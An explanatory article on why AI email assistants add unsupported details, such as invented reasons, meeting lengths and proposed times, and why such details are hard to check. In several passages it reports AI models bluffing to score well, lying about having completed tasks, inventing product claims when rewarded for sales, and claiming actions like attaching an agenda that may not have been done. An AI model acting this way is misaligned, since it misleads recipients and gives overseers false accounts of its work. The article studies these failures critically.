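# Invented details in AI-written email: how they arise and why they are hard to check

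## What email assistants do and what they add

AI email assistants suggest, complete, draft, rewrite or send messages on the sender's behalf. Google builds one into Gmail, Microsoft builds one into Outlook, and OpenAI's ChatGPT can connect to either mailbox. These assistants often add specifics that nobody gave them. For example, a user asks for a short note to postpone a meeting, and the draft also includes a reason, a new date and the length of the meeting, all worded as confidently as the parts the user asked for. Such an addition is an *unsupported detail*, a specific statement in a draft that nothing given to the system supports, whether or not it is true.

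Current assistants run on a language model, a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) trained to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. The user supplies some text, the *prompt*, and the model returns a plausible continuation. *LaMPost* (Goodman, Buehler and colleagues, 2022), a paper about an email-writing prototype for adults with dyslexia, illustrates this with the prompt "A healthy lunch includes", which a model continues with "fruits, vegetables, protein, and whole grains." The model adds these details without being given them, which is harmless in a sentence about lunches in general but a problem in a message about a particular meeting.

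### From three short replies to whole drafts

The first widely used assistant of this kind could invent very little, because it picked its replies from a list of permitted ones. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes this Google system, which put three short answers under an incoming message, each of which the user could select with one tap. It assisted with 10% of all mobile replies in Inbox by Gmail, an email app Google ran at the time. Google compiled the list from sentences that occurred often across many users, and human raters checked how the list grouped them by meaning.

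Even so, one difficulty was there from the start. The model leaned heavily towards saying yes. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" its top-ranked answers were nearly all acceptances, although nothing in the message determines whether this particular recipient can come. Google's solution was to force a refusal into the set, so that the user saw "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow" side by side. The user's tap then settled the matter. (This is a rather good solution, and it only works when the answers are short enough to show three at once.)

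Smart Compose moved suggestions into the sentence being written. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that proposes a continuation on almost every keystroke, using the words typed so far, the subject line, the previous email in the thread, the date and time, and the user's locale. A user who typed "Look f" would see "orward to seeing you". Because the suggestions no longer came from a fixed list, they could contain claims about the world. When the developers typed that they were meeting an investor next week, the model suggested "Did you want to meet him". When they changed the investor to a nurse, it suggested "her". This is a problem of bias, as Chen and colleagues say, and also an early example of an unsupported detail, since nothing in the email gave either person's gender. Google removed every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun.

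In the same paper, Chen and colleagues counted how often a suggestion matched, word for word, what the writer typed next. The models they tested scored 84% to 85% for one-word suggestions and 32% to 44% for five-word suggestions. A mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, because there are many ways to thank somebody, but the more text a system supplies at once, the more it can differ from what the writer meant.

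Large language models then made it practical to generate a whole email from a brief instruction. Users can also paste in a rough text and ask for a politer or shorter version. A rewrite starts from the user's own words, so it should add nothing, but turning a rough outline into a formal email leaves many gaps to fill. Rewriting was among the features that the 19 participants liked best in Goodman and colleagues' 2022 prototype, but the researchers judged that the models of that time might not be accurate enough for these writers.

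Whole drafts also change what the person does. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a paper on mobile email replies, reports an earlier comparison by Fu and colleagues in which suggestions of whole emails turned people into editors and helped them finish faster, while sentence suggestions left them with more sense of agency and more original content. This shift matters for invented details because a phrase like "because of a client call" stays in a draft unless the editor removes it, whereas someone writing the email would have to think of the call first.

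### What Gmail, Outlook and ChatGPT offer in late 2026

Gmail's drafting tool, "Help me write", comes in two versions with different access to the user's data. On November 10, Google (2026) began extending the simpler version to all adult users of Workspace, its suite for organizations and schools, with the feature on by default. Google labels this version "non-personalized", which presumably means that it doesn't look things up in the user's other emails and files. The fuller version is for paying customers. Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026), from May, announced that the tool can insert relevant information from Gmail and Google Drive into the draft and copy the tone of the user's earlier emails. According to Google's help page, it adds details such as flight times and hotel booking codes without explicit instructions, and a "Sources" button lists the emails and documents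 behind the draft. Researchers call tying text to supplied sources in this way *grounding*. Google warns on the same page that the features may suggest inaccurate information.

Gmail has other AI features for email as well. Suggested Replies, the successor to Smart Reply, uses the conversation to write answers in the user's style. In an example from Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, an aunt asks whether she should bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering. Only the host knows whether the family wants cake, but the tool drafts an initial answer, which the user can refine before approving it. On some Workspace plans, "Help me schedule" proposes meeting times inside an email, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*. Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail (Workspace Labs)* describes a side panel that can draft emails and look up earlier messages, Drive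 files and calendar events.

In Outlook, the user types an instruction into a box and the assistant, Copilot, writes the message. The user then adjusts its length or tone, keeps it, edits it and presses Send. Microsoft's *Draft an email message with Copilot in Outlook* also describes a chat panel, where Copilot may ask clarifying questions instead of writing a draft. This small design difference matters a lot for invented details, because asking is the obvious alternative to guessing. For replies, Copilot Chat draws on the email thread, and Microsoft's *Draft reply emails using Copilot Chat* advises users to always check names, dates and key points. A separate coaching feature comments on messages the user has already written.

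Microsoft has since gone beyond drafting. *Copilot in Outlook* (Sareen, 2026) announced agentic features in April. An *agent* is a model that takes actions itself over many steps, such as searching a mailbox or sending an email. *Microsoft adds agentic Copilot tools to Outlook inbox* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Copilot can now sort incoming mail, reschedule conflicting appointments and point out important items before the user asks, at first for customers in Microsoft's early-access program.

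ChatGPT has no mailbox, so what it can access depends on what the user connects. The apps described in OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* let it search messages, retrieve their full text, and retrieve calendar events with their titles, start and end times, locations, descriptions and attendees. OpenAI cautions that a broad search may return incomplete results. The apps can also request permission to send mail. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* covers Gmail, Calendar and Drive. It also describes a memory function that may carry information from these apps into later conversations, and tasks that start automatically when a new message arrives. Barlow (2026) tried the sending function in June for the technology site TechRadar. His article, *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, reports that he was impressed until he needed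 an attachment.

Google's example requests include "Decline the meeting on Thursday" and "Write an apology to my child's teacher for their absence." OpenAI suggests asking for a message to reschedule "my 2 pm sync" with a colleague. None of these requests includes a reason, and the last doesn't include a new time either. Google's examples each illustrate one ingredient of a good prompt, and Google tells users to be as specific as they can, but people do write to their assistants like this. Researchers call such a request *underspecified*, meaning that it leaves out information the assistant needs to carry it out properly. OpenAI's *GPT Action Library* includes sample instructions for developers who build a Gmail assistant, which direct the model to ask for clarification when accuracy requires it.

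### The message to Dana

Suppose a user types: "Tell Dana I can't make Thursday and ask to move it." The assistant has no access to the mailbox or the calendar, and it produces this draft:

> Hi Dana,
>
> I'm so sorry, but a client call has come up and I can't make our 30-minute catch-up on Thursday. Could we move it to Tuesday at 2 pm instead? I've been looking forward to it since we spoke last month.

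The email is friendly and clear, and most people would be content to receive it. But the user said only that Thursday was impossible and that they would like to move whatever was planned for then, and the model supplied the rest.

| Words in the draft | Kind of addition | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "a client call has come up" | Reason | What is really keeping the sender away |
| "30-minute" | Duration | The length the two of them agreed |
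| "catch-up" | Background | What the meeting is for |
| "Tuesday at 2 pm" | Commitment | A decision by the sender |
| "since we spoke last month" | Shared history | When the two last spoke |
| "I've been looking forward to it" | Mostly courtesy | How the sender feels |
| "I'm so sorry" | Courtesy | Nothing that anyone would check |

None of these additions was necessary. "Hi Dana, I'm afraid I can't make Thursday. Could we move it?" does everything the user asked for. Models tend to write the longer version because of how they learn and what people reward them for.

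### Kinds of unsupported detail

The additions differ in what they can do to the sender, so it helps to sort them.

Invented durations, prices, headcounts, numbers of copies and other quantities can cause problems even though they look the most harmless. If Dana has blocked out two hours and flown in a colleague, an email that calls the meeting "30-minute" will puzzle her at best, and she may cut the meeting short.

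Adding a reason is riskier, because people remember reasons and act on them. Dana may know that the client is on holiday. She may also mind coming second to a client more than getting no explanation. The true reason could be a hospital appointment that the sender doesn't want to discuss, in which case even a correct guess would be unwelcome.

Background and shared history include anything in the draft about the two people and their dealings, such as when they last spoke, how long they have known each other, and what the meeting is about. Dana is unusually well placed to notice these mistakes because it's her history too. "Catch-up" also belongs in this category. If Thursday's meeting was to be Dana's performance review, calling it a "catch-up" makes light of something she may have been dreading for weeks.

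The draft contains no claim about an action, but it easily could have. "I've attached the agenda" and "I've updated the calendar invitation" are stock phrases of office email, and a model can produce them whether or not anyone has done either. Oddly, the sender can still make such claims true, for example by attaching the agenda before pressing Send. An agent can perform these actions itself, but Barlow's trouble with attachments suggests that one shouldn't assume it did what its email reports.

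The remaining detail, "Tuesday at 2 pm", is a *commitment*, a statement that binds the sender once the email goes out, such as a proposed time or a promise. A commitment depends on a decision as well as on facts. Someone who knew enough about the sender's week could check whether the client call happened, but nobody could check the proposed time that way, because there is no correct time for the draft to match until the sender has thought about when to meet Dana.

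If the assistant had access to the sender's calendar and found Tuesday at 2 pm free, the proposed time would be feasible, but the sender might still not want to meet then. An empty slot doesn't show whether the sender keeps Tuesday afternoons clear for writing, hopes to put Dana off until next month, or thinks Dana should choose the time after being let down once already. The proposal becomes the sender's own when the sender reads it and agrees or, worse, presses Send without noticing it. If Dana then accepts, the sender has to turn up or cancel a second time.

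How a detail is sorted depends on the situation as well as the words. In the message to Dana, "30-minute" describes an existing meeting, so it is either true or false. In a first invitation, the same phrase would be a proposal, and therefore a commitment.

### Hallucinations, lies and courtesies

Researchers generally call model output that is false or has no basis in the input a *hallucination*, and they distinguish two kinds. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the input. If the draft had told Dana that the sender couldn't make Wednesday, comparing it with the request would be enough to reveal the error. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds something that the input neither states nor rules out. The client call, the 30 minutes, last month's conversation and the proposal of Tuesday are all extrinsic.

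The same wording in a draft can be an extrinsic hallucination, an intrinsic one or neither, depending on what information the system had. If the system had only the request, the 30 minutes in the earlier example is extrinsic. If it also had a calendar in which Thursday's entry runs for an hour, the figure is an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts a source. If the entry runs for half an hour, the calendar supports the figure, so it is not a hallucination.

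A person lies by asserting something they believe is false, normally to deceive, so an unsupported detail in an email is not necessarily a lie. The sender of the Dana email may never have noticed the mention of a client call. In that case, Dana has received a claim that is false, or true only by luck, and that no person knowingly made. If the sender notices the claim, knows there was no call, and sends the email anyway because it sounds better than the real reason, the sender is lying, even though software supplied the wording.

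A draft's tone is separate from its accuracy. "Can't do Thursday, pick another day" might offend Dana, but it contains nothing that the user didn't say. The polite draft reads better but adds details the user didn't supply. Anyone who judges drafts by how well they read will tend to prefer the polite one, without learning whether its contents are right.

Courtesies are the hardest to separate out. "I hope you're well" literally reports a hope the user never mentioned, but it would be silly to treat it as an invented fact, because Dana and the user both know it is a convention and Dana won't rely on it. A workable test is whether the recipient could reasonably act on the words or hold the sender to them. "I've been looking forward to it" is a courtesy by that test, but "since we spoke last month" is not, and the model has put both in one sentence. A courtesy can also contain a commitment.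 "Looking forward to seeing you on Tuesday" reads like a friendly sign-off, but Dana will take it to mean that Tuesday is settled.

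## Why a language model fills in what it was not told

A language model invents a meeting's length in much the same way as it adds a greeting to an email, because emails about meetings usually include both. It is also more likely to invent details because the people who wrote its training messages knew things that the messages didn't explain, users leave information out of their requests, and developers tend to reward answers that look complete. Researchers have tested some of these causes by experiment and inferred others from the way training works.

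### The likeliest continuation

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, in a stage called *pretraining*. The training program checks the probability the model gave to each next word in a passage, then adjusts the model to make those words slightly more probable. It does this by reducing the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to a passage $x$ from the training text. This number is smaller when the model gives the passage a higher probability, and the formula doesn't include any measure of whether the passage is true.

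People who cancel a meeting usually give a reason, so the most likely continuations of "I'm so sorry, but" are excuses, such as a client call, a scheduling conflict or a sick child. The model adds one word at a time, basing each on the words already in the draft, so once it has written "but a client", it will almost certainly go on to give a reason. It normally picks words with some randomness, so asking for the same email twice can produce two different excuses.

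The most direct evidence from email comes from Google's early systems. Smart Reply ranked acceptances above refusals whether or not the recipient was free, and Smart Compose referred to the investor as "him". Both models filled a gap with whatever was common in their training text. The same explanation probably applies to invented reasons and durations, but this is an inference.

Some facts follow no pattern, but a model trained this way will still produce answers about them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

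They also proved that errors like this are to be expected after pretraining, even if the training text contains no mistakes. The proof compares writing statements with sorting them into valid and invalid ones. A model that wrote only valid statements could also be used to sort them well, by accepting any statement to which it gave a high enough probability. So if nobody could learn to sort a certain kind of statement from the training data, no model fitted to that data will write such statements reliably. Roughly, the error rate in writing is at least twice the error rate in sorting. It follows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

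The length of a particular meeting with Dana presumably never appears in the training text, so a model has even less to go on than it does for any of those birthdays. But the proof covers only models whose probabilities closely match the training text. A model that answered "I don't know" to every hard question would make no errors, which is why Kalai and colleagues insist that hallucination isn't inevitable.

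They attribute the errors to fitting a model to the way people write, by whatever method. They reject the popular idea that the errors come from producing text one word at a time, because people speak that way too. If their account is right, it is important to know what people put in their messages.

### Writers who knew more than the thread

Suppose a manager receives the email "Are we still on for Thursday?" and replies "Sorry, the auditors are in all day." The manager knows about the auditors, but nothing in the thread mentions them. Training a model to reproduce the reply from the thread rewards it for stating a specific fact that its input doesn't contain. The model can learn that replies to such questions tend to include details like this, but it can't learn who will have auditors in on a future Thursday.

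In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) measured how often replies in chat data contain content that their source text doesn't support. In the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, one speaker sees a short snippet of text and has to inform the other about its subject. Two linguists compared 200 of the informed speakers' replies with the snippets. They judged that 19.7% went entirely beyond the snippet and another 42.3% mixed supported and unsupported content, a total of 62%. When less expert annotators judged 4,000 replies, the total was 74.4%. It was also above 60% in two other widely used collections.

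In most of the unsupported replies, the speakers gave opinions, described feelings or told stories about themselves, as people do in conversation. Dziri and colleagues counted these as hallucinations even when they were true, because the snippet didn't support them. This standard is right for training data, though it would be harsh for a human speaker, because a model trained on replies like "I went there as a child" can learn to make similar claims about a childhood it never had.

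Dziri and colleagues then trained several models on the same conversations. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, went beyond the snippet in 81.2% of its replies, and a model with a separate mechanism for reading the snippet did so in 68.5%. Both did this more often than the people whose conversations they were trained on, so the training data can't be the whole explanation. Dziri and colleagues suggest several others, including the random choice of words, but did not test them.

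A third model, CTRL, did much better. Its training included special markers that steer it towards impersonal sentences supported by the source, and only 36% of its replies went beyond the snippet. The linguists called another 42% uncooperative. These replies stuck to the snippet but didn't fit the conversation, mostly because the model had copied long stretches of text. On the other two collections, CTRL added unsupported content about as often as the human speakers did.

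The count of human replies is solid evidence that people's messages draw on information a model doesn't have. The evidence that training on such messages leads models to invent details is weaker, because Dziri and colleagues didn't train the same model on a cleaned-up version of the conversations to see how far the rate would fall. The models are also very old by now, and the conversations were about encyclopedia topics. Office email probably relies even more on missing information, because colleagues share so much background that they rarely need to spell out, but this is an inference.

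### Requests that leave things out

Users also contribute by leaving out details. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) cites an experiment in which Chang and colleagues hired people to pass on a fully specified task to a model through a chat window. The participants conveyed the whole task only 34% of the time.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested how well models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: explaining computer code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. One requirement for the travel adviser was to warn about the weather. They wrote prompts that each stated 10 of a job's requirements and left out the other 10, rotating the list so that every requirement was stated equally often. They ran three models on these prompts and used small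 programs or another language model to check whether each answer met each requirement. The language model's verdicts agreed with human ones 95.6% of the time.

Leaving out a requirement made the models meet it 22.6% less often on average, and up to 93.1% less often. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement in more than 98% of answers. This happened most often with formatting requirements, such as starting with a summary (70.7% of cases), and less often with requirements that apply only in certain situations, like the weather warning (22.9%).

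This pattern makes sense if a model guesses that a user wants what most people want. Most people want a summary at the top, so that guess succeeds. Stopping models from guessing altogether would be undesirable, because a user who had to specify the greeting, sign-off and paragraph breaks of every email would soon go back to typing emails themselves. But models also guess at details that can't be inferred from what is true of most people. Yang and colleagues tested preferences about the output, and there is no reason to expect a figure near 41.1% for private facts, such as why somebody can't come on Thursday.

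Telling the model everything also has a drawback, because models miss a larger share of requirements when a prompt contains many. The models met a single requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but with 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, met 85.0% of them and a smaller model met 79.7%. Few emails need 19 instructions, so this matters more to companies that build assistants, because an assistant's standing instructions can run to thousands of words.

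Laban and Hayashi studied what happens when users supply the missing information later. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarizing documents, and split each into pieces. A word problem about making snowballs became five messages, beginning with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and only later mentioning that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was an average of 39% lower than when the models received the original instruction all at once.

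Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, which could have caused the drop. To rule that out, Laban and Hayashi listed all the pieces in a single message, and the models kept 95.1% of their original performance. So the models could use the reworded information, and the difficulty came from getting it bit by bit.

This may be because the models often gave a full answer before they had the necessary information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on that answer after the user had supplied the real details. In programming and arithmetic, conversations where the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 64.4 where it first did so in the last fifth. All 15 models showed a gap in this direction. Nobody made the models wait, so the comparison was not an experiment on timing, and part of the gap may exist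 because a correct answer ended the conversation. In the other four kinds of task, the models usually attempted an answer on the first turn, so there was little to compare.

Laban and Hayashi deliberately kept to tasks with checkable answers and didn't test creative writing or email, but the tasks they did test closely resemble drafting. An assistant that receives "ask to move it" generally writes the email straight away instead of asking a question first. If the user then types "make it a bit friendlier", the model revises a text that already contains the invented half hour.

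### When guessing earns more than leaving a blank

A model fresh from pretraining can continue text but isn't yet a good assistant. Developers then train it further on examples and rewards, which is called *post-training*, and compare it with rivals on standard tests called benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues argue that these tests encourage bluffing, for the same reason that a student shouldn't leave a multiple-choice question blank. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but under its marking guide an admission of ignorance might still score lower than an answer containing invented facts.

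Let $p$ be the probability that the model's best guess is right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns $p$ points on average and leaving a blank earns 0. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever $p$ is above zero.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the people setting the test choose and announce. The average score for guessing becomes

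$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A blank still scores 0, so guessing is better when this expression is positive. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, or $p - pt > t - pt$, which simplifies to $p > t$. With this penalty, the model does best by answering only when its confidence is above $t$.

If, for example, 40% of meetings like the one in the message to Dana last half an hour, a model with no other information should have a confidence of 0.4 that "30-minute" is correct.

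| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong length | Average score for writing "30-minute" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Write it |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.2 | Write it |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | Leave it out |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | Leave it out |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | Leave it out |

(Kalai and colleagues print a cost of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but 0.75 divided by 0.25 is 3.)

The case for a high threshold is unusually strong in email, because the user loses nothing when the length is left out. "Could we move it?" is a complete request, while a quiz answer with a blank in it is a failure. Most benchmarks mark answers right or wrong, so they give no credit for leaving out a detail that the reader doesn't need.

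However, the calculation assumes that the rater knows the right answer. A rater who compares two drafts of the message to Dana during post-training doesn't know how long the meeting is. Suppose the rater spots a wrong length one time in ten, gives the draft −3 points when that happens, and gives it 1 point otherwise. The length is wrong 60% of the time, so the rater catches it 6% of the time, and the average score is 0.94 − 0.18 = 0.76. Writing "30-minute" scores well again, despite the penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that their definition of an error doesn't cover cases that one can judge only with context from outside the prompt. The proposal of Tuesday at 2 pm fits the scheme even less well, because a commitment has no right answer yet.

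The algebra is correct, but its role in how real assistants behave is an inference, because Kalai and colleagues didn't train one model under right-or-wrong marking and another with penalties and compare them. They also note that post-training reduces some errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so its effects are mixed.

### Training models to sell

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) compared the same models before and after rewarding them for sales. They used two small models with freely available weights, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Each model was given descriptions of electronic products from Amazon and wrote two sales pitches for each product. GPT-4o mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches and the reasoning behind them. In a second version of the training,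 the model also learned to predict what the customers would think of each pitch.

The models then wrote pitches for products they hadn't seen in training, and GPT-4o checked these against the product descriptions for misrepresentation. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.28% to 2.41% with the simpler training and to 2.60% with the customers' thoughts added. Qwen's rose from 0.91% to 1.43% and 1.27% respectively. One example closely resembles an invented detail in an email. Before training, one model's pitch for a watch case didn't say what the case was made of. After the simpler training, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after the fuller training it described soft, flexible silicone, which wasn't in the product description.

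These effects are small. The largest increases are about three extra misleading pitches per thousand for Llama and five for Qwen. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from one training method and the rise from the other. Training did make Llama more persuasive, including to real people, who preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons. Qwen's sales hardly improved, yet its misrepresentation rose too, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the inventions won customers over. El and Zou had no comparison model trained on randomly chosen pitches, so part of the rise may come from the extra training itself.

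Similar experiments with election messages and social media posts usually increased misleading content too, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where it fell from 7.78% to as low as 5.53%. So rewarding a model for pleasing an audience can make it invent more without anyone asking it to, though it doesn't always. Email assistants don't normally compete for customers, but people who choose between drafts are also an audience.

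### Missing images and newer models

OpenAI tested a simpler case of missing information by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. According to *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the company's o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time. GPT-5, which replaced o3 that August, did so 9% of the time.

OpenAI's explanation is that models that reason before answering can learn during training to be overconfident, or to lie about having completed a task, because doing so earns a high reward. This is consistent with the scoring argument, but the test can't confirm it, because o3 and GPT-5 differ in many ways besides their rewards and OpenAI doesn't isolate which difference mattered. The test does show that a model can give a specific answer with no information to base it on, and that a developer can make this much rarer.

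The improvement extended beyond missing images. In conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI found deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's when it reasoned first. With web search, GPT-5's reasoning answers were also about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. However, other frontier models have shown very high rates of describing absent images.

Missing information is also harder to detect in email than in the chart test. A question about a chart makes it obvious that there should be a chart, so a careful model can detect that it is missing. The request "Tell Dana I can't make Thursday" doesn't show that the length of the meeting is missing. That gap appears only when the model starts to write a phrase that needs a number, and even a model that reliably reports missing files might make one up.

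For incomplete requests, the more capable models of 2025 weren't clearly better than the weaker ones. In Laban and Hayashi's conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 lost about the same share of their performance as far smaller models did. Reasoning before answering didn't help either. The two reasoning models' responses were 33% longer on average, and longer responses tended to contain more assumptions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model o3-mini did guess more of the unstated requirements correctly than the other models, at 44.7%, but this helps only when the answer can be guessed.

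Updates can also make a model worse at guessing requirements the user hasn't stated. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama, and found that large drops in compliance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to make its answers easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask it to. So an assistant that has always left the reason out of a cancellation may start supplying one after an update, even if the prompt stays the same.

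## Why there is often nothing to check a draft against

Someone checking the message to Dana could ask whether the material given to the assistant supports each statement, and whether the statement is true. The material can support a false statement or fail to support a true one, as four phrases from the draft show.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the request | "I can't make", if the sender really is busy on Thursday | "on Thursday", if the sender misremembered and the meeting is on Wednesday |
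| Not supported by the request | "30-minute", if the meeting happens to last half an hour | "a client call has come up", if the sender is really going to hospital |

Software that can check a draft only against the request can identify a phrase's row but not its column. Comparing the two texts shows that "Thursday" appears in the request and "a client" doesn't, but it doesn't reveal the mix-up over Wednesday or the hospital appointment. Adding the calendar would help with Wednesday, but the software would then have two conflicting sources and no way to determine which is right.

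More searching can bring a checker close to the truth about public matters. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe an AI-drafted outreach message that credited a lawyer with an appeal court decision in a case he had written about but never litigated. The message went out unchecked, and fact-checking software that their company sells later flagged the claim. A checker with access to court records could find out who argued a case, but there is no public record of why someone is unavailable on Thursday.

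*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a standard called *attributable to identified sources*, which tests whether a source supports a statement and deliberately sets aside whether the statement is true. A statement $s$ meets the standard if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to $P$, $s$", where $P$ is the passages offered as the source, with a level of confidence the tester chooses. If a request for an email says only that the sender can't make Thursday, that statement passes, but "a client call has come up" fails even if there really is a client call. The standard takes the source as given and leaves its reliability to a separate check.

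The reader may combine facts and use common sense. In the paper's example, a short biography gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, which support the statement that he was 25 when it came out. The reader also has to work out what the words refer to, and so first expands "he was 25 years old" into a full sentence about Harrison and the album. The standard fits email less well here, because it assumes two people who communicate only by text and know nothing else about each other. Such a reader couldn't tell what "Same place as last time?" refers to, but Dana would know which café the sender meant.

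### Where the facts are

A statement's *ground truth* is the facts or decisions that would settle whether it is true. The ground truth for the length of an existing meeting is probably in a calendar. But calendars are imperfect records, because people book an hour out of habit, forget to enter phone calls, and block out whole afternoons as "busy".

Even with good records, a checker can go wrong if it treats a missing entry as proof that a detail was invented. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models spot invented references in academic papers. Letting GPT-5.1 search three publication databases raised the share of invented references it caught from 84% to 97%, but also raised the share of genuine ones it wrongly flagged from 41% to 48%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although real papers are often missing from one database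 or another. A checker that found no client call in the sender's calendar and concluded that the call never happened would be making the same mistake with a much less complete record.

Some details in an email are *private facts*, which only the sender or a few people know and no record available to the system contains. If the sender and Dana last spoke by email, the mailbox may contain the conversation, but if they talked in a corridor, only the two of them know about it, and they may remember it differently. Only one person may know the reason for missing Thursday. Software can't check a draft against these facts, but the sender can by reading it.

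Nobody has decided on the meeting time yet, so there is nothing to check "Tuesday at 2 pm" against. Even a perfect record of the sender's past meetings would at best allow a good prediction of the time.

For some phrases, no fact settles whether they are true. The sender may not have thought about the meeting since agreeing to it, or may have mixed feelings, and then "I've been looking forward to it" is neither clearly true nor clearly false. Similarly, "a quick chat" has no exact length at which it becomes wrong. These phrases are mostly harmless, but two careful people counting errors can count them differently.

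### Comparing a draft with what the sender wrote

One test for invented details is to take an email somebody sent, ask an assistant to write it from a short instruction, and compare the two. Suppose the original was "Hi Dana, I'm so sorry, but a dentist's appointment has come up and I can't make Thursday. Could we move it to Friday at 10 instead?"

A test that counts shared words can reward invention. The draft with the client call scores very well because it has the same apology and sentence structure as the reference email, puts a proposed time in the same place, and differs mainly in the few words that matter. The safe version, "Hi Dana, I'm afraid I can't make Thursday. Could we move it?", shares fewer words and would lose marks for leaving out the dentist, which the assistant knew nothing about.

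Comparing the meanings would be better, but the email the sender wrote is only one of many that would have been right. The sender could instead have given no reason, asked Dana to choose a time, or offered three.

The sent email contains some evidence. If it mentions a dentist, the client call in the draft is probably wrong. But if it doesn't say how long the meeting is, we can't tell from it whether "30-minute" is correct. People also tell white lies about why they are busy, so the dentist appointment may be made up too. If the sender started from an AI draft, the sent email may include a detail the assistant invented, and anyone checking the draft against that email would count the detail as correct.

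### How support checkers work

A support checker, which is often another language model, compares the draft with the supplied sources instead. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a typical design. The checker splits the text into separate claims, judges each claim against the context, and calculates a score:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of claims}}$$

The message to Dana might yield eight claims. The request supports two of them, that the sender can't make Thursday and wants to move the meeting. It doesn't support the other six: a client call has come up, the meeting lasts 30 minutes, it is a catch-up, the sender can meet on Tuesday at 2 pm, the sender and Dana spoke last month, and the sender has been looking forward to the meeting. The score is 2/8, or 0.25.

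Each step can go wrong. A program that looks for factual statements may skip the riskiest detail in the email because it appears in a question, "Could we move it to Tuesday at 2 pm instead?" Finding evidence is easy when the only source is a one-line request, but a search through a full mailbox can miss the relevant message. For the judging step, *HalluScan* instructs the model to use general knowledge as well as the supplied context. That helps with claims about geography, but it may also lead the model to accept an invented meeting length because most catch-ups last about that long.

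Hobbs and Hinson's software adds more safeguards. It breaks a claim into parts and asks at least two language models from different companies closed questions about each part. It starts with even odds that the claim is supported and adjusts them by a limited amount for each answer. It counts an answer that contradicts the claim only if a second model agrees, and it adds a third model unless the first two are both confident that the claim is supported.

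Hobbs and Hinson tested their software in November 2026 on LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of 29,320 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Averaged over the collection's eleven datasets, the software correctly classified 81.9% of the supported claims and 77.2% of the unsupported ones. The mean of the two rates, about 79.5%, matches the best single model on the public leaderboard. Hobbs and Hinson have a product to sell, but they stopped changing the software before the test and released its result for every claim, so others can check the score.

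One of the models inside the software, used alone, kept 89.1% of supported claims but caught only 66.6% of unsupported ones, a lower share than the full software caught. The gap was widest on summaries of news articles, which were mostly accurate with one wrong detail, as many AI-written emails probably are. The single model caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries, and the full software caught 33. In about half of the cases that only the full software got right, its success depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time.

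The software did only modestly better with short sources, which should be easier to check against. It scored 81.0% on documents of under 200 words and 77.4% on those of 800 words or more, although the two groups contain different mixtures of datasets.

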